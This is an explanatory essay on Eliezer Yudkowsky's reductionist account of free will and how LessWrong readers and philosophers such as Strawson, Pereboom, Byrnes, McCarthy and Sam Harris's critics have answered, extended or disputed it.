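In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky argues that people think they are the ultimate source of their actions, even though those actions have earlier causes, because they examine their motives one at a time. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to run into a fire to save some children. Her fear of the fire has a strength of 6, her empathy for the children 4, and her sense of duty and her dread of guilt 3 each. None of the last three could outweigh the fear alone, but together they come to 10, so she runs in. If she later goes through them one by one, she finds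 that none was decisive. She may then conclude that they weren't decisive together either, and that something else must have made the decision.

She can also think of cases in which she would not have acted on a motive. She would have left the orphanage to burn if she had needed to run into the building next door to prevent a nuclear war. So burning orphanages don't compel her, and it seems she must have made an additional choice to *let* her empathy win. Yudkowsky answers that the threat of war would have given her a stronger motive to go next door. He counts all the factors, and the way they combine, as her will.

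When she focuses on her empathy, the rest of her mind does the focusing and could override the empathy, so the empathy feels like something outside her that she is free to accept or reject. When she turns to her sense of duty, the empathy goes back to being part of the "I" that looks on. No motive ever seems to be *her*, so she gets the impression of a chooser behind them all.

Yudkowsky did not test any of this, but it is more specific than most of his account. It implies that the impression should be strongest when several motives are closely balanced, and weak when one overwhelms the rest.

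### Writing one's own life

Even an author may not be the ultimate source of what he chooses for a character. Yudkowsky recalled a paper, which he could no longer find, that distinguished "Author" control from "Author*" control. He has Author control over Brennan, a character in his stories. He can make Brennan step off a cliff, or make him kinder or more stupid, and he decides everything in Brennan's past. Such control over oneself might seem more than enough for free will, but Yudkowsky had Brennan join a secret society because he wanted to write about that society, and he doubts he could have chosen not to want to.

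To have Author* control, a person would have to write her entire existence without that existence having influenced her first. Yudkowsky thinks even a time machine wouldn't make this possible. He imagines a woman, Jane, who goes back in time, builds herself out of raw atoms and arranges her own childhood, up to the moment when she leaves for the past. Jane controls her whole life, but the Jane who does the arranging is a product of the childhood she arranges. One can also ask why this loop exists at all, and the answer can't be that Jane wrote the laws of physics that allow it. A single decision raises the same problem, because it depends on beliefs, morals and emotions that the person making it did not create from nothing.

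The philosopher Galen Strawson reaches a similar result with his Basic Argument. People do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least mentally. That requires her to have chosen to be that way, based on preferences she already had. But then she must have chosen those preferences too, and so on without end. Jane's time machine turns this endless series into a loop, but she still makes every choice from a position she inherited. Neither argument depends on determinism, since a person doesn't choose the random events in her brain either.

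Strawson infers that nobody can be morally responsible in the ultimate sense, in which a person could deserve heaven or hell. Yudkowsky agrees that the demand is impossible to meet but asks why anyone should read it into the feeling of freedom and then call the feeling false. He would rather find out when the feeling occurs. He thinks he has it when he believes he could carry out any of several actions, doesn't yet know which he will take, and is judging their consequences by his emotions and morals. If this is what the feeling indicates, it is usually accurate.

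One reader objected that people can't decide what their sensations indicate, and the objection has some merit. The conditions Yudkowsky lists might reliably cause people to feel that they are the ultimate sources of their choices. He would then have explained that feeling *away*, like the traveler's mirage.

### The exchange with Kip Werking

Werking commented that the paper was probably his own draft, and Yudkowsky agreed. In the latest version, Werking called the impossible kind of control "novelist control". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what people want when they want free will.

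Werking said nobody had ever doubted that people have the local control Yudkowsky described, so it was odd to call that free will. He thought people since the ancient Greeks had wanted protection from the threat "that my entire life destiny was fixed, before I was born" by circumstances outside their control. To show that local control gives no such protection, he imagined a person whom an alien created five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple, and who picks it up because she wants to. Werking said this would terrify nearly everyone, and that the alien would be only part of the reason.

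Yudkowsky was pleased to have defined free will as something ordinary, and answered, "Hooray, I made it add up to normality!" He mainly wanted to save the sensation of freedom, and he pointed out that the apple might not produce that sensation if the desire was too strong to leave any doubt. He also thought the story is frightening in large part because of the alien, which may have further plans for its victim, while physics has none. Evolution is in between, since it gave people impulses that conflict with their conscious goals but is not intelligent enough to outwit them.

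Yudkowsky told Werking that, in the idea of a life fixed before birth, "the problem word is simply *before*". Within time, the future comes after the present, and people's decisions cause it. If time is viewed from outside, past and future both exist, and neither is fixed earlier than the other.

Werking replied that "fixed" can mean *becoming* settled or *being* settled, and that he needed only the second meaning. This is a good answer, because he can state his worry without confusion about time by saying that the whole of a person's life follows from the laws and conditions that held before her birth.

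Yudkowsky's best response was that, under physical laws, the past follows from the future just as the future follows from the past. One might as well say that a woman can't choose to enter the orphanage because the child's later survival determines her decision. It is true that one time can follow from another without being controlled by it. But Werking could reply that people regard the past as outside their control and the future as partly up to them. That is why it matters to them that the future follows from the past. The premise about *P*₀ in the Consequence Argument is also that the past is outside our control.

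Werking admitted that he had no data on what people mean by free will and called for large surveys. Later experiments give each man some support, since confusion with fatalism explains some but not all of the conflict people report.

### An alien who creates Lenin

Yudkowsky had considered a similar alien in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, published two days earlier, on June 13, 2008. He argues there that an adding machine built out of Lego really adds, even though it works deterministically and somebody designed it to add. He thinks the same is true of choosing. In his example, two slightly different versions of a man named John stand outside the orphanage, torn between fear and duty. John-1 runs away and John-2 rescues a toddler. Yudkowsky calls this "the very essence of moral responsibility" and thinks it makes no difference whether an alien planned the outcome when it built John.

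He then supposes that an alien created Lenin, knowing that Lenin would enslave millions. He says Lenin would still be a jerk, and the alien would be a bigger one. He makes an exception for an alien mechanism that overrides Lenin's decisions. Otherwise, he thinks only things that play a role in a person's brain should affect her moral responsibility.

This extends screening off from prediction to blame, which the formula can't justify. A perfect forgery of a banknote does everything a genuine note does, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. Responsibility might depend on history too. One commenter noted that even compatibilists tend to treat someone whose mind has been manipulated differently from someone who merely lives in a deterministic world.

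The philosopher Derk Pereboom turns this into an argument against compatibilism. He describes four versions of a man named Plum, who murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists influence Plum's reasoning as he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Each Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, so each has the kinds of control that compatibilists usually require. Pereboom expects readers to say that the first Plum isn't responsible. He finds no difference between any version and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either.

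The programmed Plum is very close to Yudkowsky's Lenin. Yudkowsky agrees with Pereboom that the man's history makes no difference, but he reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that the programmed man is responsible because the ordinary man is. The choice between them depends on whether it is more obvious that ordinary people are responsible or that programmed people are not. Yudkowsky could argue that the second judgment is unreliable because people are reacting to the sinister programmer. If so, they should find Plum more responsible if a freak accident had shaped his brain in the same way.

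The philosopher Patrick Todd makes the objection without asking about blame. In his version, Diana designs a person named Ernie. If she really gave him free will, Todd asks, why isn't she worried that he won't use it as she would like? Yudkowsky could answer that being confident about what someone will do doesn't make that person unfree. A woman may be certain that her honest friend will return her lost wallet, and he still returns it freely. But Diana, unlike the woman, chose the other person's character so that he would do what she wanted. Under Yudkowsky's rule about the brain, that fact has no weight in judging Ernie.

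## How readers have used, answered and disputed the exercise

Yudkowsky first meant to leave free will as an open practice problem, as he said in some of the posts that set it up. He later found he needed to write out the whole solution. LessWrong's wiki now keeps the problem and the answer on separate pages, and Yudkowsky created the page that leads to his answer. An older version of that page, *Free will (solution)*, asked readers to make "a very serious effort" of their own before opening the posts it listed.

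The claims on these pages have become milder. Editors of the LessWrong wiki once described the problem as "fully and completely dissolved" on the site. They later changed this to "generally considered fully and completely dissolved", which describes opinion on LessWrong and could be true even if the solution is wrong. On the spoiler page, free will used to make "a good exercise" for aspiring reductionists, who try to explain things in terms of their parts. In the current wiki text, it "might make a good training problem".

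The wiki invites people to try the exercise but sets no standard for passing, and the evidence that anyone tried it comes from scattered posts and comments. Reducing Suffering's *Why Free Will Is Not an Illusion* describes one of the clearer cases of a changed mind. The writer had argued in 2007 that everyone should assume they have libertarian free will, since people without it have no libertarian control over what they believe. In the summer of 2008, the writer read Yudkowsky, tried to fit his arguments into this framework, and eventually decided that the framework made no sense.

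### Four attempts

A student called Solvent summarized Yudkowsky's answer for a university course on free will, in *My summary of Eliezer's position on free will*. Solvent's example was a choice between going to an engineering lecture and staying home on Facebook. Solvent wrote that the brain has to "pretend" that it could choose either option in order to compare the outcomes. A commenter replied that the brain doesn't have to pretend, because the person doesn't yet know what she will do.

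Another commenter thought Solvent had left out the main point, that control requires determinism, and proposed defining control as the extent to which a person's preferences change the probability of an action. By this definition, a fan of the television series *Fringe* controls whether he watches the finale but doesn't directly control his heartbeat, even though his heartbeat is more deterministic. The definition improves on requiredism but also undermines it, because a woman whose preferences can move the probability of an action from 1 percent to 99 percent has a great deal of control without determinism.

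In 2012, when LessWrong was reposting the Sequences for discussion, a reader suggested that people believe in free will because their models of themselves are imprecise. If someone knows only that a number is 10, 11 or 12, its square could be 100, 121 or 144. In the same way, a person who asks herself what she would do in some situation gets several possible answers. When the situation arises, she does one thing and can't tell why from her model, so she calls whatever made the difference "free will".

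Someone asked why, in that case, people don't think a mechanical random number generator has free will, since they can't predict that either. The reader answered that humans pursue goals and make up reasons for what they do, and that evolution made them hard to predict so that rivals couldn't exploit them. The imprecise model is a good start under the terms of the assignment because it is a mechanism. The evolutionary part is the kind of story Yudkowsky had ruled out, and the question about the generator needed a better answer.

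A local group tried the problem at a meetup in 2019 and published the result as *Solution to the free will homework problem*. They looked for an algorithm that would answer "yes" to "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?" Their algorithm searches for an imaginary history that branches off from the real one and ends with a different breakfast. It rejects any history that conflicts with what the person knows, but ignores her knowledge that the history didn't happen. Since she doesn't know exactly how her own mind makes decisions, nothing else she knows rules out her having chosen a different breakfast.

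This comes closest to what Yudkowsky asked for, because anyone can run the procedure on new cases and check whether its answers match people's. The group found a difficult case: "Could you have burned all that money instead of spending it?" Most people know they would never burn their money, so the algorithm seems to output "no", but it is natural to say that they could have. Yudkowsky's planner handles this case better, because it labels an action "reachable" before evaluating whether it is a good idea. The group explained only one side of the debate and called their solution incomplete.

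In 2022 another reader argued that a program's choice is as free as an immaterial soul's, because nobody can know the program's output without computing it. The argument started from a result in computer science that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. The reader accepted that this would also give a light switch free will. But light switches don't argue about free will, so whatever they share with people can't explain why people do. The reader also asked whether free will exists, which Yudkowsky had told people not to do, and published the argument with a note saying they did not currently endorse it.

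### Byrnes and the Active Self

In *The Active Self*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) gives an account that can answer the question about the random number generator. He starts from the idea that the brain is always learning to predict what will happen next. It soon learns to predict a rock. It can't predict the specks in television static, but they don't matter, so it stops paying attention to them. But a live mouse's movements keep attracting its attention and surprising it.

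Byrnes thinks the brain forms a concept, which he calls "vitalistic force", for things like the mouse. People often treat their own reactions as properties of the things that cause them, as when they call a joke funny. With the mouse, they treat their surprise as a property of the animal, so it seems unpredictable *in itself* and not just hard for them to predict. They don't do this with a complicated clock, because they attribute their surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together.

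A related concept is "wanting". People say that a thing *wants* a result when they can predict the result but not the movements that lead to it. For example, someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but she can predict that the coffee will end up in his mouth.

A child who has learned these concepts by watching people and animals then applies them to her own mind. When an idea appeals to her, she thinks of ways to make it happen. She can't predict which ways will occur to her, but what she had in mind often happens. This fits the pattern for wanting, so her brain concludes that something inside her is doing the wanting. Byrnes calls this supposed thing the Active Self. Its unpredictability seems to be part of its nature, so a mechanism underneath it seems as impossible as a square circle.

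Byrnes agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says about determinism. He tells people who ask about free will that the laws of physics predict that a person will think a choice over and then decide, so determinism works *through* her decision. But he thinks this leaves out why people resist the idea so strongly. Yudkowsky's explanation is that determinism seems to rule out every action except one, whereas in Byrnes's account any mechanism should be disturbing, even one that involves chance.

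This could explain a result that is a problem for the planning account. In the experiment by Nahmias that Cova describes, people read about a planet where every decision is determined. Far fewer of them thought the inhabitants could act freely when the story said brain processes caused the decisions than when it said thoughts and desires did. An Active Self can have thoughts and desires but not neurons working underneath it. However, nearly everyone who read about Jill and her brain scanner said that she voted of her own free will. If people think of a chooser as unpredictable by nature, perfect prediction should have bothered more of them. Perhaps they didn't picture the brain processes, because the story described her considering how to vote.

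Byrnes also thinks the Active Self is a learned concept that some people lose. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, which he last revised in July 2026, he discusses people who reported after extensive meditation that they had no sense of agency, couldn't make decisions, and seemed to watch their lives unfold. Yet many of them were writing books or pursuing tenure, so they were evidently still planning. If these reports are accurate, planning isn't enough to produce the feeling of free will, and Yudkowsky's account is incomplete.

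The two accounts also differ about which motives feel like part of oneself. Byrnes considers someone who says she wants to get up in the morning but can't, because her pillow is so soft. She is drawn both to getting up and to staying in bed. The wish to get up comes with a thought about herself getting up, so she credits it to the Active Self. The wish to stay comes with a thought about the pillow, so it seems like an outside force. Yudkowsky thinks that any motive feels external while a person is examining it. If she examined her wish to get up, he would expect it to start feeling like something she could accept or reject, while Byrnes would expect it to still feel like hers.

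Byrnes warns readers not to be too sure that they have moved past their confusion about free will. Someone may explain how choices fit into physics and still talk about "applying willpower to fight laziness" without knowing what that involves in her brain. If he is right, a person can finish Yudkowsky's exercise and still have most of the intuitions behind it.

### McCarthy and Drescher

Yudkowsky's planner closely resembles an earlier model by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divided a decision into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers. If *Result*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows when the agent does *a* in situation *s*, then for two actions:

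*Choose*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂

In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can choose between an action that leaves him with $2 million and one that leaves him with $1 million. A theory that lists only these results is nondeterministic, because they don't settle what he will do. Adding the rule for choosing and John's preference for being richer makes it certain that he will take the first option. McCarthy thought people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options. This is also the central idea of Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness*, published three years later.

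McCarthy also noted, as Yudkowsky did not, that people usually discard actions with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest, and may say of a discarded one, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". If fear can remove an action in the same way, this might explain why a woman with a phobia of red candies says that she can't take one.

McCarthy thought that whether something has this simple kind of free will depends on how it works inside. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by comparing moves has it, but one that looks up the same moves in a table does not. He doubted that most animals have it, and he proposed a test for apes. An ape would pull a lever to send a prize left or right through six baffles, each of which could deflect the prize either way, making 64 possible arrangements. If the ape practiced on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without trial and error, it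 would probably be working out the consequences of its choice.

Gary Drescher, another AI researcher, also described choice as a mechanical process in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. In his view, a machine makes a real choice when it works out what each action would lead to and selects one on that basis, even if it was always going to select that one.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have made a great discovery. He wrote in a 2009 comment that plenty of "moderately good reductionists" had refused to be confused by free will, and he compared finishing off the problem to using nuclear weapons on the remains of a dead horse. His main addition to the earlier models was an explanation of the argument over free will. McCarthy explained why people feel that they have options, but said little about why determinism seems to take those options away. Yudkowsky tried to explain this by describing a clash between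 "reachable" and "impossible" and people's faulty pictures of cause and effect.

### The missing philosophers

A critic on LessWrong complained that the community treated free will as solved because of some blog posts that "merely" explained compatibilism, a view philosophers had discussed since at least Hume. The critic found nothing in the posts that engaged with the common objections to compatibilism or with anyone who argued against it. A slim majority of philosophers were compatibilists, but the critic thought it would be hard to find one who specialized in free will and considered the question settled.

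A defender replied that compatibilism was more than twice as popular as the next option. The defender also asked how the first person to settle a question could ever say so if she had to wait for everyone else to agree. This is a fair point, since a proof can be correct before anyone has read it. But it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky has settled the question, which depends partly on whether he has answered the best objections.

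The 2020 survey of philosophers partly supports both sides. Compatibilism had about three times as much support as libertarianism, but about 30 percent of philosophers favored a view that compatibilists reject. The survey question covered only free will itself, and a philosopher can be a compatibilist and still think that Yudkowsky is wrong about where the feeling of freedom comes from.

Yudkowsky relied on a similar distinction in another LessWrong discussion. Another contributor had argued that the site's philosophy belonged to a tradition going back to W. V. Quine, who treated philosophy as continuous with science. Yudkowsky answered that the position he cared about was that particular cognitive algorithms produce the debate about free will, not that libertarian free will doesn't exist. He asked for an example of a philosopher who had broken down a question this way. The contributor suggested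 Eric Schwitzgebel's work on why introspection causes philosophical confusion, and a reader suggested Sarah-Jane Leslie's work on why people accept sentences like "tigers eat people" even though most tigers never do.

This is a reasonable defense of the exercise, which asks readers to explain the debate, but a weaker defense of Yudkowsky's own answer, because he also makes claims about what "could" means, what control requires and who deserves blame. Chisholm had published his objection to the conditional meaning of "could" 44 years earlier, and anyone who uses that meaning to defend free will needs to answer it.

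### From the feeling to the ability

Even a complete explanation of why people feel free might not settle whether they are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's posts objected that it was pointless to argue against free will from the assumption that a person is an algorithm, since anyone who believes in traditional free will would reject that assumption. Explaining how the debate arises can still weaken the case for traditional free will. If people would feel free with or without it, the feeling is no evidence that they have it, though this doesn't show that they lack it.

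In *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* (2026), a LessWrong writer called Julius responded to the author and podcaster Sam Harris, who argues that free will is an illusion. Harris asks people to think of a film. Most of them know *The Wizard of Oz*, but he says they weren't free to choose it if it didn't come to mind. He concludes that people only witness their decisions.

Julius wrote down the steps he noticed himself taking when he tried this. He set a goal, recalled some films, imagined saying each title, judged how much he liked it, and settled on one. He thought these steps explained his feeling that he could have picked another film, meaning that he would have if his reasons had been different. He also thought they showed that the feeling was accurate, because his deliberation produced the choice. If somebody had told him halfway through that everyone would laugh at *My Little Pony*, he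 might have answered differently. So in his view, asking whether someone had free will means asking, "Did your algorithm run?"

One commenter under *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* described almost the same process in support of libertarian free will. In the commenter's account, the unconscious mind proposes actions and the conscious mind chooses among them. If this mechanism is partly indeterministic, the person could have done otherwise even with an identical past. The steps Julius noticed would be the same with or without indeterminism, so noticing them can't settle which kind of freedom he has.

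Another commenter thought Julius and Harris agreed about how the brain works and disagreed only about words. Julius conceded that they disagreed little about the physical world, but he thought his way of dividing it up was more useful. Harris compares being persuaded by an argument to being pushed off a cliff, and Julius wanted a concept that distinguishes the two.

Julius then wrote a reply to himself, *Contra Myself on Free Will*. He compared people who feel free to a woman who sincerely believes she is psychic. She is having some real experience, but her sincerity doesn't make her psychic, and people who feel free might also be giving a real experience the wrong name. He imagined showing a college freshman photographs of his future: a degree in accounting, a job at Intuit, a wife and two children, and a house in Plano, Texas. Julius thought the freshman would stop feeling free, although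 his future was no more determined than it had been five minutes earlier. The feeling therefore seems to depend on ignorance.

Yudkowsky would expect this, since one of his conditions for the feeling is not yet knowing what one will do. It also doesn't make the feeling false. Someone who is told how a novel ends may stop feeling suspense, but she was right before that she didn't know the ending. Julius acknowledged another problem with the example, which is that someone who learns his future can try to change it, so the photographs might not stay accurate. He had suggested erasing the freshman's memory afterward, but admitted this was a weak fix.

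He was more troubled by what his view implied about responsibility. He had argued that punishment should aim only at preventing future harm, because nobody is the ultimate author of what they do. In the second essay he imagined a woman who kills her children because she no longer wants them, and who can never have more. She poses no further danger, and only one police officer knows what she did. Punishing her would seem to prevent no future harm, yet letting her go seemed monstrous to him. He also noticed that if a murderer doesn't deserve hatred, since he never chose the causes of his actions, then a saint doesn't deserve admiration either.

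Julius considered saying that people deserve some blame simply because their own deliberation produced the wrongdoing, even though they didn't create themselves. He called this "agent-desert", but he wasn't sure it could avoid leading back to the cruelty he wanted to rule out. When a reader objected to the story about the mother, he granted that it might be too convoluted to work. He also agreed that "free will" was probably the wrong term, and he thought switching to "self-determination" might resolve half the dispute.
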